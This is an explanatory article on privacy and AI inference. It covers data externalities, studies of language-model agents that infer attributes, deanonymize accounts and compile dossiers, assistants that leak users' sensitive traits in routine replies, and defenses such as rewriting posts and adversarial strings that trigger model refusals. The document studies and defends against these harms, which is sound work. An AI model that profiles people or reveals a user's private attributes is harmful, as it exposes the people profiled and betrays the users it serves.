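For example, suppose each member of a 101-person fitness group values privacy at $100 per unit of variance, so having their exact score known costs them $100. The first member to sell their exact score will want at least $100. The sale also cuts the variance for each of the other 100 members from 1 to 0.84. That costs them $16 each, or $1,600 in total, and nobody compensates them.

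Someone who sells after one other member has only 0.84 left to lose and will accept $84. After ten sales the price is $65, and it approaches $60 as more people sell. Suppose each score is worth $80 to the company. After paying more for the first few, it can buy the rest for little over $60 and make nearly $20 on each. Yet each seller is $100 worse off in privacy than if nobody had sold, and the company has gained only $80 per score. The trade therefore destroys value, even though every seller accepted a price that covered their own remaining loss.

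Acemoglu and colleagues show that people share too much data when prices are too low, and that closing a data market can leave society better off. Competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse. The researchers propose a trusted intermediary that would transform people's data to remove what it reveals about others before a platform received it.

Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2022), in *The Economics of Social Data*, study a company that buys consumers' data and sells what it learns to firms that set prices. In their model, the company earns the most by removing identities and selling only information about demand in the market as a whole. In the fitness example, buyers would learn a group's average but nobody's own score. This anonymity protects the individual part, but it also makes the common part cheap to buy. One person's record hardly changes the average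 of a large group, so a person who expects everyone else to take part loses almost nothing by joining and will do so for almost no payment. Buyers still learn the common part, and that costs each member up to $40. As the number of consumers grows, the company can keep the entire value of the information.

Data externalities can also benefit other people. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) gives the example of Google Flu Trends, which used people's searches to estimate how much flu was going around. When sharing mostly helps others, people left to themselves may share too little. The same work points out that useful statistics of this kind often need only aggregated data.

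When some people refuse to share their data, this can also affect what companies learn about others. In *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry*, Aridor, Che and Salz studied records from a company that worked with online travel sites before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018. The number of consumers the company could observe fell by about 12.5%, as some people refused consent. But the company could track the remaining consumers for longer, and they became more valuable to advertisers on average.

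The researchers attribute this to the many privacy-conscious people who had previously deleted their cookies, the small files that websites use to recognize a browser. Someone who did this every week looked like a series of new visitors with short histories, which made everyone's records harder to interpret. Once these people could opt out properly, they disappeared from the data, and the remaining records became easier to interpret. The people who opted out were probably better protected, but those who stayed lost some protection that they may not have known they had.

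### When a minority's consent decides for everyone

The few people who disclose an attribute determine what a company can infer about everyone else, a problem Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014) call the "tyranny of the minority" in *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent*.

The American retailer Target is one example. Some customers told the company they were expecting a child by signing up for its baby registry. Target's analysts looked at what those customers had been buying and used the pattern to estimate which other shoppers were pregnant. A shopper couldn't prevent this by staying off the registry, because the pattern came from other customers' data.

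The minority who share their data can be very small, because the accuracy of a statistical pattern depends mainly on their number and hardly at all on their share of the population. A random sample of 1,000 people can estimate a percentage to within about three points in a city of 100,000 or a country of 300 million. Barocas and Nissenbaum conclude that individual consent loses much of its practical importance once a company has enough data from those who agree. If a privacy campaign persuaded 95% of a large company's customers to refuse, the company's model could still be almost as good as before.

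The argument is weaker when the minority who volunteer their data are unusual, although a company can correct for that with a small random sample, as the radio study did. The company also needs an observable trait that correlates with the attribute, so data from volunteers, however many there are, won't reveal a stranger's password or what someone told a friend in confidence.

Refusal protects the common part of an attribute only if nearly everyone refuses. In the fitness example, if 99 people in a group of 100 refuse and one shares, the uncertainty about each of the 99, measured as variance, still falls from 1 to 0.84.

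## What can current AI infer from the traces people still leave?

Someone who declines an insurer's app and skips every optional question still leaves traces elsewhere, such as forum comments, photographs and entries in public lists. Most of these used to be safe in practice, because hardly anyone would spend days finding and connecting them just to learn about an ordinary person. The US legal term for this protection is *practical obscurity*.

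*AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen et al., 2026) points out that courts have recognized that compiling information can harm privacy even when every source was public. In 2014, the Court of Justice of the European Union ordered Google to stop listing a 1998 newspaper notice about a man's debt. US courts have treated long-term tracking of a person's movements as a search under the Fourth Amendment, although anyone could have observed each movement.

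### From a remark to an attribute

In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested whether language models could guess personal attributes from ordinary posts. One well-known example, also used in *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), is a comment by someone who gets stuck waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, complains about the price of "34d", and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. Hook turns are characteristic of Melbourne traffic, 34D is a bra size, and *Twin Peaks* first aired in 1990. A model can infer that the writer is probably a woman in Melbourne, aged 45 to 50. Any of these clues could mislead, since people watch reruns and buy clothes for others.

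Staab and colleagues applied the method to 520 Reddit users. The best model's first guess was right for about 85% of the attributes tested, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human readers. But the correct answers were labels people assigned after reading the same profiles, so the test could show that a model matched careful readers, but not that it noticed things they would miss.

Later systems read far more text. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoProfiler, which divides the work among four *agents*, language models that carry out a task in several steps and can use tools. One plans, one collects posts, one extracts attributes, and one resolves contradictions. They work through a person's history in batches of ten posts. On synthetic comments with known answers, AutoProfiler inferred occupation correctly 95.4% of the time,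 compared with 73.9% for the method of Staab and colleagues using the same model.

Du and colleagues then ran AutoProfiler on 250 very active Reddit users, who had written an average of 857 posts and comments each. It inferred about 86 attributes per person. Fewer than 5% of the users had revealed an explicit identifier such as a name, but many had revealed where they lived, what they had studied, or facts about their health and families. The researchers found the inferred attributes well supported by the posts, but they had no independent record of the users' lives, so an attribute inferred from a joke or a lie could have counted as correct.

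A second test used 220 Twitter accounts of public figures, researchers and PhD students, whose details the team could check elsewhere. Software first masked names, places, organizations and numbers. The attributes AutoProfiler inferred were still correct 86% of the time for public figures and 90% for PhD students. In an illustration based on this test, two Filipino slang words and a mention of breastfeeding left after the masking were enough to suggest the writer's cultural background and that she had a child. Each profile cost $0.59 and took about 30 seconds, compared with the hour or so that Du and colleagues estimate a person would need.

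AutoProfiler works less well on people who post little. The Reddit users also seem to have protected themselves somewhat, because those who revealed more sensitive facts tended to reveal fewer identifying ones. This protects them only as long as nobody can connect the account to a name.

### From attributes to a name

A few ordinary attributes can single out one person. Suppose a forum user's comments suggest that she is a woman who lives in a city of two million, works as a structural engineer and studied at a particular university. About one million of the city's residents are women. If one in 2,000 of them is a structural engineer, 500 remain, and if one in 250 of those went to that university, two remain. The real number would be larger if most of the city's engineers studied there.

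Du and colleagues tried this by hand on the ten Reddit users whose profiles seemed most identifying. They used the search filters on LinkedIn, where people list their jobs under their real names, to narrow the candidates to fewer than five for each user. For one user, location, occupation, education and gender left a single match. AutoProfiler had also inferred that person's marital status and a past family trauma.

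Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, automated the whole process. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent a description of each user and let it search the web. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and abstained on nearly all the rest, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile.

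Two measures describe such a result:

precision = correct identifications / all identifications made

recall = correct identifications / all people it could have identified

Here precision was 226/251, or 90%, and recall was 226/338, or 67%. An attacker can usually raise one by giving up some of the other. For example, an attacker who names people only when the evidence is overwhelming makes few mistakes but misses many targets.

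These users were easier targets than most because they had never tried to hide. Someone who links to LinkedIn in their profile has little reason to avoid mentioning their employer or home town in comments. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their recall may be too high, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should be similar for other users, since a careful attacker abstains when unsure. Even if it is, precision would fall. If an attacker made the same 25 wrong guesses about 338 users who were more guarded, but only 25 right ones, precision would be 50%.

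A second experiment started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. It had four stages:

- **Extract.** A language model summarizes what each person has revealed.
- **Search.** Software turns the summaries into lists of numbers, so that similar summaries get similar numbers, and picks the 100 closest candidates.
- **Reason.** One model selects the likeliest candidate or abstains, and a stronger model checks the choice.
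- **Calibrate.** The stronger model gives a confidence score, and the attacker accepts only matches above a chosen threshold.

For comparison, the researchers adapted a method that Narayanan and Shmatikov used in 2008 to match anonymous Netflix ratings with public film reviews. Their version compares fixed lists of traits, such as programming languages, cities and employers.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
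|---|---|---|
| Comparing lists of traits | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Search alone | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Search and reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The reasoning stage matters most when the attacker wants to be nearly certain. It also makes the attack less sensitive to the number of candidates. Recall at 90% precision fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000, and the researchers project about 45% with a million.

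To avoid relying on people who had linked their own accounts, Lermen and colleagues also split single Reddit accounts in two and tried to match the halves. In one test, the halves came from before and after a one-year gap, much like an abandoned account and its replacement. At 99% precision, the attack matched a third of users. Two halves of one account are probably more alike than two accounts someone deliberately keeps separate, so this test is probably also biased toward success.

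The other split test used only opinions about films, and recall depended heavily on how much people had written. At 90% precision, the attack matched 3.1% of users when the two halves of their writing had one film in common, and 48.1% when they had ten or more. Saying less still protects people in this setting, though few could guess how many film reviews would put them at risk.

Lermen and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could identify scientists from interviews about their use of AI. Anthropic had published 125 of these interviews after removing some identifying details. The agent tried to identify 33 of the scientists and named 11. The researchers judged nine of the names correct but could not fully verify the matches.

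### Dossiers on consenting volunteers

An investigator who already knows a person's name can look for everything else. Chen and colleagues describe how facts from unrelated sources can combine to reveal the name behind an account, even when no single source connects the two. A student posts a picture of an email accepting their first research paper, with the name and title hidden. Another post praises the food near campus and shows the city, which has only one university. The conference's published list of accepted papers includes the student's name.

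Chen and colleagues' system, IcebergExplorer, starts with little more than a name and an affiliation. They report over 90% factual accuracy within ten minutes, for less than $3 per person. They also found cases in which AI search tools still showed details from posts people had deleted.

Paleka and colleagues investigated people in much more depth, using an agent that wrote dossiers on about 140 volunteers only from sources that anyone can query, some for a fee. According to 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese report on the study, the average dossier had 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100. The 89 volunteers who read theirs in full and answered a questionnaire rated its accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average. The median volunteer counted 11 surprising findings, and 27% thought the contents could seriously harm them or people close to them.

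Some of these findings were facts the volunteers had never posted. The agent compared the dates of one person's relationships and found that two had overlapped, revealing an affair the volunteer had thought "well hidden". It worked out another's home address from the family's email domain, which contained a shortened form of the street name and house number. It linked a third to their father, though neither had publicly acknowledged being related. A fourth volunteer's dossier described their father's disappearance, which most of their friends didn't know about. Antipov (2026) adds in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, a Russian report on the study, that some of the material in the dossiers came from disclosures by relatives and acquaintances.

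The researchers also hired three professional investigators to answer 88 questions about seven of the volunteers, covering family, relationships and where they lived. The investigators could use their usual tools, including AI. They spent about four hours per person and answered 55% of the questions correctly, at an average cost of $284. The agent reached the same score for $16, and scored 78% when it spent an average of $70.

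Seven people is a small sample, and the rules put the investigators at a disadvantage. As Antipov explains, they couldn't interview witnesses, visit places or use some of their normal sources. The comparison therefore covers only online research, which is one part of an investigator's job.

### Cheaper detective work or a new ability?

Lermen and colleagues argue that language models threaten privacy mainly by making an old kind of investigation cheaper. They credit Staab and colleagues with the observation that the models use signals a skilled investigator would also recognize. The alternative view is that the models also find things no investigator would have found.

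Some evidence supports the alternative. According to Antipov, the agent answered 15 of the 88 questions that no investigator could answer. About 12% of the volunteers doubted that a specialist could have compiled their dossier.

But the investigators had only about four hours per person, while the median volunteer estimated that a human would need 30 hours to compile a dossier like theirs. The agent's score rose from 55% to 78% when it spent more, and the investigators' scores might also have risen with more time. Researchers could separate the two explanations by letting investigators work until they stopped making progress, then checking which answers only the agent had found. The published examples, such as the overlapping relationships and the email domain, are clever, but a person could follow each step.

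The evidence so far favors the view that AI reduces the work of making inferences people could already make, though a large enough reduction can make a new kind of search possible. Matching 987 LinkedIn profiles against 89,000 accounts involves about 88 million possible pairs, which no team would judge by hand, although a person could judge any one of them.

The difference matters little to someone who was relying on obscurity. At the investigators' average rate of $72 an hour, 30 hours of work costs $2,160. An employer would have to pay investigators more than $1 million to research 500 applicants that thoroughly, while the agent could compile full dossiers on them for $50,000, or investigate them at the $16 level for $8,000.

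But if AI mostly makes existing traces cheaper to use, a fact that leaves no trace should remain hard to discover. The agent failed to answer 22% of the questions correctly even when it spent $70 per person. The film test also suggests that people with few traces are much harder to match. So withholding information still works, but only when it keeps evidence from existing instead of leaving it scattered.

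Companies are starting to combine these abilities with other ways of identifying people. In September 2026, Lacsina reported in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* that the facial recognition company Clearview was testing a tool that uses a face match to search for a person's possible addresses, employers, associates and social media accounts. Such a tool could start from a photograph of a stranger, whereas Paleka and colleagues' agent needed a name.

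AI companies could train their models to refuse such requests. Among the volunteers, 42% thought AI assistants should usually refuse to profile people, and 14% thought they should usually help. Refusals would make casual snooping harder but wouldn't stop someone who runs a model on their own computer. AutoProfiler still inferred PhD students' attributes with 84% accuracy when it used Llama-3, a model that anyone can download.

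### What a phone or assistant can give away

People also entrust private information to devices and services. Bot Mutiny's *Harvard Study Reveals AI Smartphone Privacy Leakage* (2026) reports that 465 participants installed PRIVA-SEE, a research tool that sends smartphone data to a language model. Like many ordinary apps, it requested access to their photos, calendars, locations and contacts. The model then speculated about sensitive attributes, such as health conditions and political beliefs, and explained its reasons. Someone who lets an app see their calendar to schedule a meeting may therefore also disclose a pattern of medical appointments.

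A personal AI assistant creates a different risk, because it writes to other people on the user's behalf. Suppose a user has told their assistant, but not their employer, that they have diabetes. The assistant books a hotel through a colleague and asks for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies. The colleague can probably guess that the user has diabetes, even though the message never mentions it.

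In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They invented ten users and gave each assistant a memory of the user's background and everyday activities. They added records that pointed to one of ten sensitive attributes, such as pregnancy, a religion or financial distress. The assistant had to answer routine messages about hotels, travel, meals and work schedules. A separate language model played the recipient, read only the incoming message and the reply, and tried to guess the user's sensitive attribute.

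A recipient might guess correctly by luck, so the researchers repeated each task without the sensitive records:

inferential leakage = share guessed with the records − share guessed without them

The table covers only tasks that the assistant could complete without accommodating anything in the sensitive records, and it shows the results when the recipient had three guesses. Direct disclosure means the reply named the attribute or used a close synonym. The columns overlap because a recipient will usually guess an attribute that the reply names.

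| Model | Direct disclosure | Inferential leakage | Direct disclosure with privacy instructions | Inferential leakage with privacy instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 10.3% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Sonnet-5.5 | 5.1% | 26.1% | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 3.7% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 34.0% | 55.7% | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse-Spark-1.3 | 55.2% | 61.3% | 14.7% | 37.4% |

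Instructions to protect privacy nearly eliminated direct disclosure in three of the models, but much of the inferential leakage remained. The instructions barely affected how well the assistants did the tasks. GPT-6.1-Sol's replies met all of the user's necessary requirements 94.8% of the time with the instructions and 95.1% without them. An assistant could often be more discreet and just as helpful, for example by asking whether the room has a refrigerator without mentioning medical supplies.

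The percentages probably overstate the risk from any one message, because an attribute counted as leaked if at least one of five sampled replies revealed it. Some of the inferential leaks were also obvious, such as a reply that mentioned carrying insulin on a flight but counted as inferential because it didn't contain the word "diabetes". A human hotel clerk may pay less attention than a model that has been told to guess, although a colleague who already knows the user might need fewer hints.

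Users can't easily prevent this kind of leak by withholding information, because the assistant needs some private information to be useful. The user may never see the sentence that revealed the attribute, and the recipient may not have been looking for it.

### Wrong conclusions that nobody corrects

About 97% of the volunteers in the study by Paleka and colleagues found at least one error in their dossiers. This is consistent with an accuracy rating of 8.2 out of 10, because a long document can contain a mistake even if its error rate is low. According to Antipov, a detailed check of 20 dossiers found that about 3% of the statements were false and another 2% were impossible to judge. If each statement independently has a 3% chance of being false, a dossier with 100 statements has a 95% chance of containing at least one false statement.

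Some errors were harmless, as when the agent thought a Facebook page that a family had made for its cat was the profile of a volunteer's sister. But it also wrongly suggested that another volunteer had exaggerated their achievements, a claim the volunteer said could end a career. According to the Chinese report, 13% of the false statements assessed could have caused major harm. A reader who has confirmed a dozen facts in a dossier is likely to believe the next statement even if it is false.

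A larger share of matches will be wrong when some of the people an attacker searches for have no account to find. In the LinkedIn experiment, every target had a Hacker News account among the candidates. The method correctly matched 45.1% of targets at 99% precision, which implies about five wrong matches per 1,000 targets. Suppose an employer runs the same search on 10,000 job applicants, only 100 of whom have accounts, and the rate of wrong matches is the same for applicants with and without accounts. The search would correctly match about 45 accounts and attribute about 50 to the wrong people, so more than half of its matches would be false.

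People who buy or build AI tools for open-source intelligence may not know how often those tools fail. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey, examines four case studies and finds that none used an open dataset on which others could repeat the evaluation. Nobody had measured how often the system with the most complete design invented facts.

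A wrong inference can lose someone a job just as a correct one can, and the person's silence may make the mistake last longer. The volunteers could spot the errors because the researchers showed them their dossiers. A job applicant normally wouldn't know a dossier existed, so they couldn't correct it.

Someone who discovers that a system has inferred something false about them may have to disclose private information to correct it. If an insurer wrongly infers that a customer has diabetes, the most convincing reply is a blood test result, the kind of record the customer had chosen to withhold. If the customer says nothing, the insurer keeps its estimate and may even treat the silence as confirmation. A wrong inference can therefore put the same pressure on someone to disclose as a correct one.

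## Does adding noise, planting falsehoods or refusing everything help?

Besides leaving a question blank, people can try to protect their personal information by rewriting their posts to remove clues, planting false details among the true ones, or refusing every question of a certain kind, whatever the answer would be.

### Rewriting text before posting it

People often can't tell what their comments reveal. The commuter who complained about a hook turn probably didn't realize that it pointed to Melbourne. In *Data Defenses Against Large Language Models*, Agnew, Jiang and colleagues (2024) looked for defenses people could apply themselves, since other remedies usually depend on institutions that move more slowly than the technology. Their method alters a text to make inference harder, but in a later test on invented comments, it cut the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o only from 71% to 65%.

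Staab and colleagues developed a stronger approach that sets one language model against another:

1. An attacker model reads a comment, guesses an attribute such as the writer's home town, and explains the guess.
2. A second model rewrites the words that gave the attribute away, for example by changing "hook turn" to "junction".
3. The attacker tries again on the new version, and the two models repeat the process for several rounds or until the guesses fail.

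Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran the later test in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*. They refined this loop in a method called TRACE, which gives the rewriting model the attacker's full chain of reasoning and a list of the words that most influenced the guess. The list comes from the attention weights of a small open model, which indicate how much that model draws on each word as it produces an answer.

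The table shows how often three attackers guessed correctly when GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, did the rewriting.

| Attacker | Original comments | After the earlier loop | After TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 67.6% | 37.1% | 26.9% |
| GPT-4o | 71.2% | 39.1% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.4% | 37.7% | 33.9% |

Rewriting hides some attributes better than others. With a small open model as the attacker, TRACE cut correct guesses about location from 74% to 7%, but about income only from 51% to 41%. Correct guesses about gender fell from 79% to 53%, little better than chance.

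Rewriting also changes what people say. A language model scored the rewritten comments for meaning, readability and invented content. TRACE got 81% and 87% in two comparisons, while the earlier loop got 92% and 88%.

Some posts need personal details. A parent asking how to get a baby to sleep has to mention the baby. In *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026) therefore have a model work out what the writer is trying to do, then keep the details that serve that purpose and blur or remove the others. Across eight attributes, this cut the attacker's accuracy from 65% to 35% on one set of Reddit-style texts and from 61% to 41% on another. The rewrites scored 92% on both sets on a combined measure of quality and similarity to the original. The earlier loop scored 79% and 72%, but it protected people better on the second set, cutting accuracy to 33%.

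A user who sends drafts to a company's model for rewriting also gives that company the original text. Running the rewriting model on their own computer avoids this.

### Will a rewritten post stay safe?

The table suggests that some protection is lost when the attacker changes. Gemini was hardly better than GPT-3.5 at inferring personal information from the original comments, but it was seven percentage points better on the ones TRACE had rewritten. GPT-3.5 was the attacker during the rewriting, so TRACE removed the clues GPT-3.5 could use and probably left some that only Gemini could use. The rewriting still halved Gemini's accuracy.

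Yan and colleagues also tested a defense that depends much more on the particular model. It adds a string of characters to the otherwise unchanged comment to make the attacker's model refuse to answer. Software finds the string by swapping characters at random, up to 10,000 times, and keeping changes that make the model more likely to begin its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize". On one version of Llama, the attacker's accuracy fell from 57% to zero.

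A string tuned on three Llama models also worked on two newer, smaller ones, cutting accuracy from 33% to 7% on one and from 54% to zero on the other. But Qwen2.5, a model from another family, tended to keep guessing even after it had begun to refuse, so Yan and colleagues had to use a different string that steered it toward wrong answers. Tuning a string requires access to the model's internal probabilities, so they couldn't do it for GPT or Gemini. An attacker who notices the string can delete it and read the original comment.

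A writer has to choose a defense before posting, but an attacker can wait years for a better model. Deleting the post later doesn't help if someone has already copied it. Lermen and colleagues identified several scientists from Anthropic's interviews despite the redactions. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the clues models use may change, and that their method doesn't guarantee protection in the worst case.

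Small clues also add up. Suppose an ordinary comment multiplies the odds of a particular home town by 3, and rewriting the comment reduces that factor to 1.2. One rewritten comment reveals almost nothing, but if the clues are independent, 20 of them multiply the odds by 1.2²⁰, or about 38, which is more than three of the original comments would. Rewriting therefore gives more protection to someone who posts occasionally than to someone with hundreds of comments under one name.

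### Planting false details

Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum made the best-known case for false data in their book *Obfuscation* (2015), which defines obfuscation as deliberately adding misleading or confusing information to interfere with surveillance. They argue that most people can't realistically refuse to provide data, because they need credit, insurance and jobs. People also know far less about the companies that collect their data than those companies know about them. They can use obfuscation without anyone's permission.

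Brunton and Nissenbaum also point out that obfuscation can succeed even if it works only for a while. In the Second World War, bombers dropped strips of foil that looked like extra aircraft on radar. The strips only had to confuse the operators until the bombers had passed. Someone hiding a chronic illness needs protection for much longer.

The book also considers ethical objections, including that false data is dishonest and can spoil records that others use for good purposes. Brunton and Nissenbaum think that whether using false data is justified depends on the person's aim and whether they had a better option.

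Random noise often fails because it doesn't look like real activity. Suppose someone makes ten searches about diabetes in a month, and a browser tool adds 800 fake searches spread evenly over 400 topics. Each topic gets two fake searches, so diabetes has 12 and still stands out. The tool would do better to pick nine other illnesses and search for each as persistently as the user searches for diabetes. If the ten illnesses were equally common and the fake searches were convincing, an observer would have a 10% chance of picking the right one.

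Nissenbaum and Daniel Howe had released such a tool, TrackMeNot, in 2006. It sends made-up queries to search engines alongside the user's own. In 2010, Sai Teja Peddinti and Nitesh Saxena showed that standard machine-learning software could pick out many of the real queries if it had some of the user's earlier searches.

Paleka and colleagues tried planting false details about one volunteer in their study of AI-written dossiers. According to 爱范儿, the decoys were reversible and meant to go unnoticed by other people. They included an acknowledgement of an invented girlfriend in a research paper, a false birth year and home town on social media, and slightly changed internship dates on LinkedIn.

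The agent compared sources and wrote in the dossier that the person was deliberately but mildly obscuring information. Only the invented girlfriend had any effect, and checking that story raised the agent's costs by 5%, or about $5 for a dossier of average cost.

The made-up girlfriend may have been the best decoy because no older record contradicted her. A false home town has to agree with everything else online about the person, including traces people rarely think about. For example, programmers use Git to save versions of their code, and the agent in this study could infer their time zones because Git records the local time of each change.

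The test involved one person and a handful of cautious decoys. Someone who had given a false birth year on every account from the start, or who had little else online, might have done better. The result shows that an agent can detect this kind of deception, but not how often it would.

A person caught planting false information can end up worse off than if they had planted none. An employer who finds conflicting internship dates may suspect the applicant of inflating their experience, and has no reason to guess that the false dates were meant to protect the applicant's privacy.

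Economic theory suggests that decoys will become less useful as checking gets cheaper. In *Calibrated Bait*, Gans (2026) studies fake passwords that alert a company when an intruder uses them. Suppose a real password is worth $10 to an intruder and using a fake one costs the intruder $10. If a share f of the passwords are fake, checking a password before using it saves the intruder an average of 10f dollars. When checking costs $1, the company can make up to 10% of the passwords fake before the intruder starts to check. When checking costs ten cents, the limit is 1%.

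Gans shows that making passwords easier to check can lead intruders to trigger fewer decoys but steal just as many real passwords. A company that counted its alerts would then wrongly think it had become safer. The theory is about passwords, but planted personal details have a similar weakness, since they work only on readers who don't think it worthwhile to check them. Their one advantage is that readers sometimes remain unsure even after checking, because it is hard to prove that an invented girlfriend doesn't exist.

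### Refusing whatever the answer is

In 1974, the CIA used a ship called the Glomar Explorer to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine. The journalist Harriet Phillippi later requested records about the agency's attempts to keep the story out of the press. The CIA replied that it could neither confirm nor deny that such records existed, and lawyers now call this a *Glomar reply*.

A Glomar reply, in which an agency will "neither confirm nor deny" that it has records, protects a secret only if the agency also gives it when there is no secret. Suppose people ask the FBI whether it has investigated their neighbors. If the FBI said "no records" about those it had never investigated and gave the Glomar reply about the rest, people would soon understand the Glomar reply as a yes. The US Justice Department therefore tells agencies to use the reply consistently, whether or not they have records.

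Refusing to answer a question can reveal information if you have answered it before. In a report covering 2014, Reddit said it had never received certain secret national security orders for user data. The following year's report left that statement out, and when users asked about it, Reddit's chief executive said he had been advised not to say anything either way. Many users concluded that Reddit had received an order. They would have learned almost nothing from the same refusal if the company had never commented on the subject.

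A person can adopt the same policy. Someone who never answers health questions on application forms will leave the diabetes question blank whether or not they have diabetes. The likelihood ratio for that person is 1, so an insurer that knew about the policy would learn nothing from the blank.

But an insurer usually sees only a blank form and knows only how applicants behave on average. In the earlier example, 240 of 1,000 applicants didn't answer the question, and 60 of those 240 had diabetes. If one more applicant, who doesn't have diabetes, refuses on principle, the insurer's estimate for everyone who doesn't answer falls from 25% (60/240) to 24.9% (60/241). That applicant's own risk may be no higher than the overall average of 10%, but the insurer still treats them as about a 25% risk.

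The policy works much better when many people follow it. If half of all applicants refused to answer, regardless of whether they had diabetes, and the rest behaved as before, 80 people with diabetes and 540 without it would not answer. The insurer's estimate would fall to about 13%.

A person could also make the policy visible in advance, for example by turning on Global Privacy Control, a browser setting that sends every website they visit a request not to sell or share their data. A diabetes site and a shoe shop receive the same signal, so it doesn't reveal why the person visited either. It may still suggest that they care about privacy more than most people do.

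A person who always refuses to answer loses the most when the truthful answer would help them. An insurance applicant without diabetes, for example, gives up the lower premium that a truthful "no" might bring. If they make an exception and answer, anyone who knows about it will take their later refusals as a sign of bad news, so refusing will no longer protect them from those people.

### When hiding becomes evidence

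In 2014, the Princeton sociologist Janet Vertesi described trying to hide her pregnancy from online advertisers. She browsed baby websites through Tor, software that conceals who is visiting a site, and paid for baby items in cash or with gift cards. She also asked friends and relatives not to mention the pregnancy on Facebook. When an uncle congratulated her in a Facebook message, she deleted the conversation and unfriended him.

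Her husband then tried to buy $500 worth of Amazon gift cards with cash so they could order a stroller. A notice in the shop said that the company might limit purchases of prepaid cards and had to report excessive ones to the authorities. The pregnancy seems to have stayed hidden from advertisers, but Vertesi wrote that the whole effort had made her look like a criminal.

Police and prosecutors have used gaps in phone records in a similar way. On the night in November 2022 when four students were murdered in Moscow, Idaho, Bryan Kohberger's phone stopped connecting to the network at 2:47 am and reconnected at 4:48 am. In a sworn statement supporting Kohberger's arrest, police acknowledged that the phone might have been out of range, switched off or in airplane mode, but said the gap was consistent with an attempt to hide his location during the murders. He pleaded guilty in 2025.

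A silent phone is weak evidence by itself. Suppose, with invented figures, that a town has 25,000 innocent adults, that 5% of them have their phones off at a given hour, and that a murderer would switch theirs off 90% of the time. About 1,250 innocent people would have silent phones, so the chance that any given silent phone belongs to the murderer is less than one in a thousand. The police in Idaho also had DNA from a knife sheath and video of a car like Kohberger's.

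The same reasoning can harm innocent people. In 2007, German police arrested the sociologist Andrej Holm on suspicion of belonging to a militant group. He had gone to a meeting without his mobile phone, and investigators treated this as a sign of conspiracy. Holm spent about three weeks in custody. Germany's Federal Court of Justice later canceled the arrest warrant because the evidence was too weak, and prosecutors dropped the case in 2010.

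## What does differential privacy promise, and what does it leave open?

A policy of never answering health questions protects someone only if the insurer knows about it, and an insurer that sees a blank form usually doesn't know. In the 1960s, survey researchers found a way around this by having everyone answer and using a random device to make some of the answers false, at a rate everyone knows.

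### Answers that may be false

In *Randomized Response* (1965), Warner proposed a way to stop people from refusing to answer or lying when interviewers asked embarrassing questions. In one version of the method, the respondent spins a spinner out of the interviewer's sight, then makes a true or a false statement depending on where it stops. The interviewer knows the odds but not the result.

Suppose the spinner points to "true" with probability 3/4, and 100 of an insurer's 1,000 applicants have diabetes. On average, 75 of those 100 answer "yes", and so do 225 of the other 900. A "yes" therefore raises the probability that an applicant has diabetes from 10% to 75/300, or 25%. A "no" lowers it to 25/700, or about 4%.

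The insurer can still work out how common diabetes is. If a share d of applicants have it, the expected share who answer "yes" is

y = 0.75d + 0.25(1 − d) = 0.25 + 0.5d

so the insurer estimates d as 2y − 0.5. With 300 answers of "yes" from 1,000 people, that gives 10%.

The insurer needs more people to get a precise estimate. Warner calculated that when half the population has the attribute, a survey with this spinner needs about 400 respondents to match 100 who all answer truthfully. By the same formula, it needs more than nine times as many when only 10% have it. But direct questions can be less accurate when some people lie. In one of Warner's scenarios, 60% of people belong to a group and 30% of its members deny it. With 1,000 respondents and a spinner that points to "true" 70% of the time, the randomized survey's average squared error is only 5% of the direct survey's. This assumes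 that people trust the spinner enough to follow it.

### The general definition

In 2006, Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced the idea behind *differential privacy*, which extends this kind of protection to any computation on personal data. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, give the standard definition. Let D and D′ be any two databases that differ only in one person's record, which may be changed or missing. A randomized computation M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

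P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

The number ε, or *epsilon*, sets the strength of the protection. Since D and D′ can trade places, no output can be more than e^ε times as likely with one version of a person's record as with the other, where e is about 2.718. With the spinner, a "yes" is three times as likely from someone with diabetes (3/4) as from someone without it (1/4), and a "no" is three times as likely the other way round. The largest likelihood ratio is therefore 3, so e^ε = 3 and epsilon is ln 3, or about 1.1.

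The table shows what different values mean for someone whose prior probability of having diabetes is 10%. It assumes that their record has no connection to anyone else's.

| Epsilon | Largest likelihood ratio | Highest possible posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11% |
| 1.1 | 3 | 25% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 45% |
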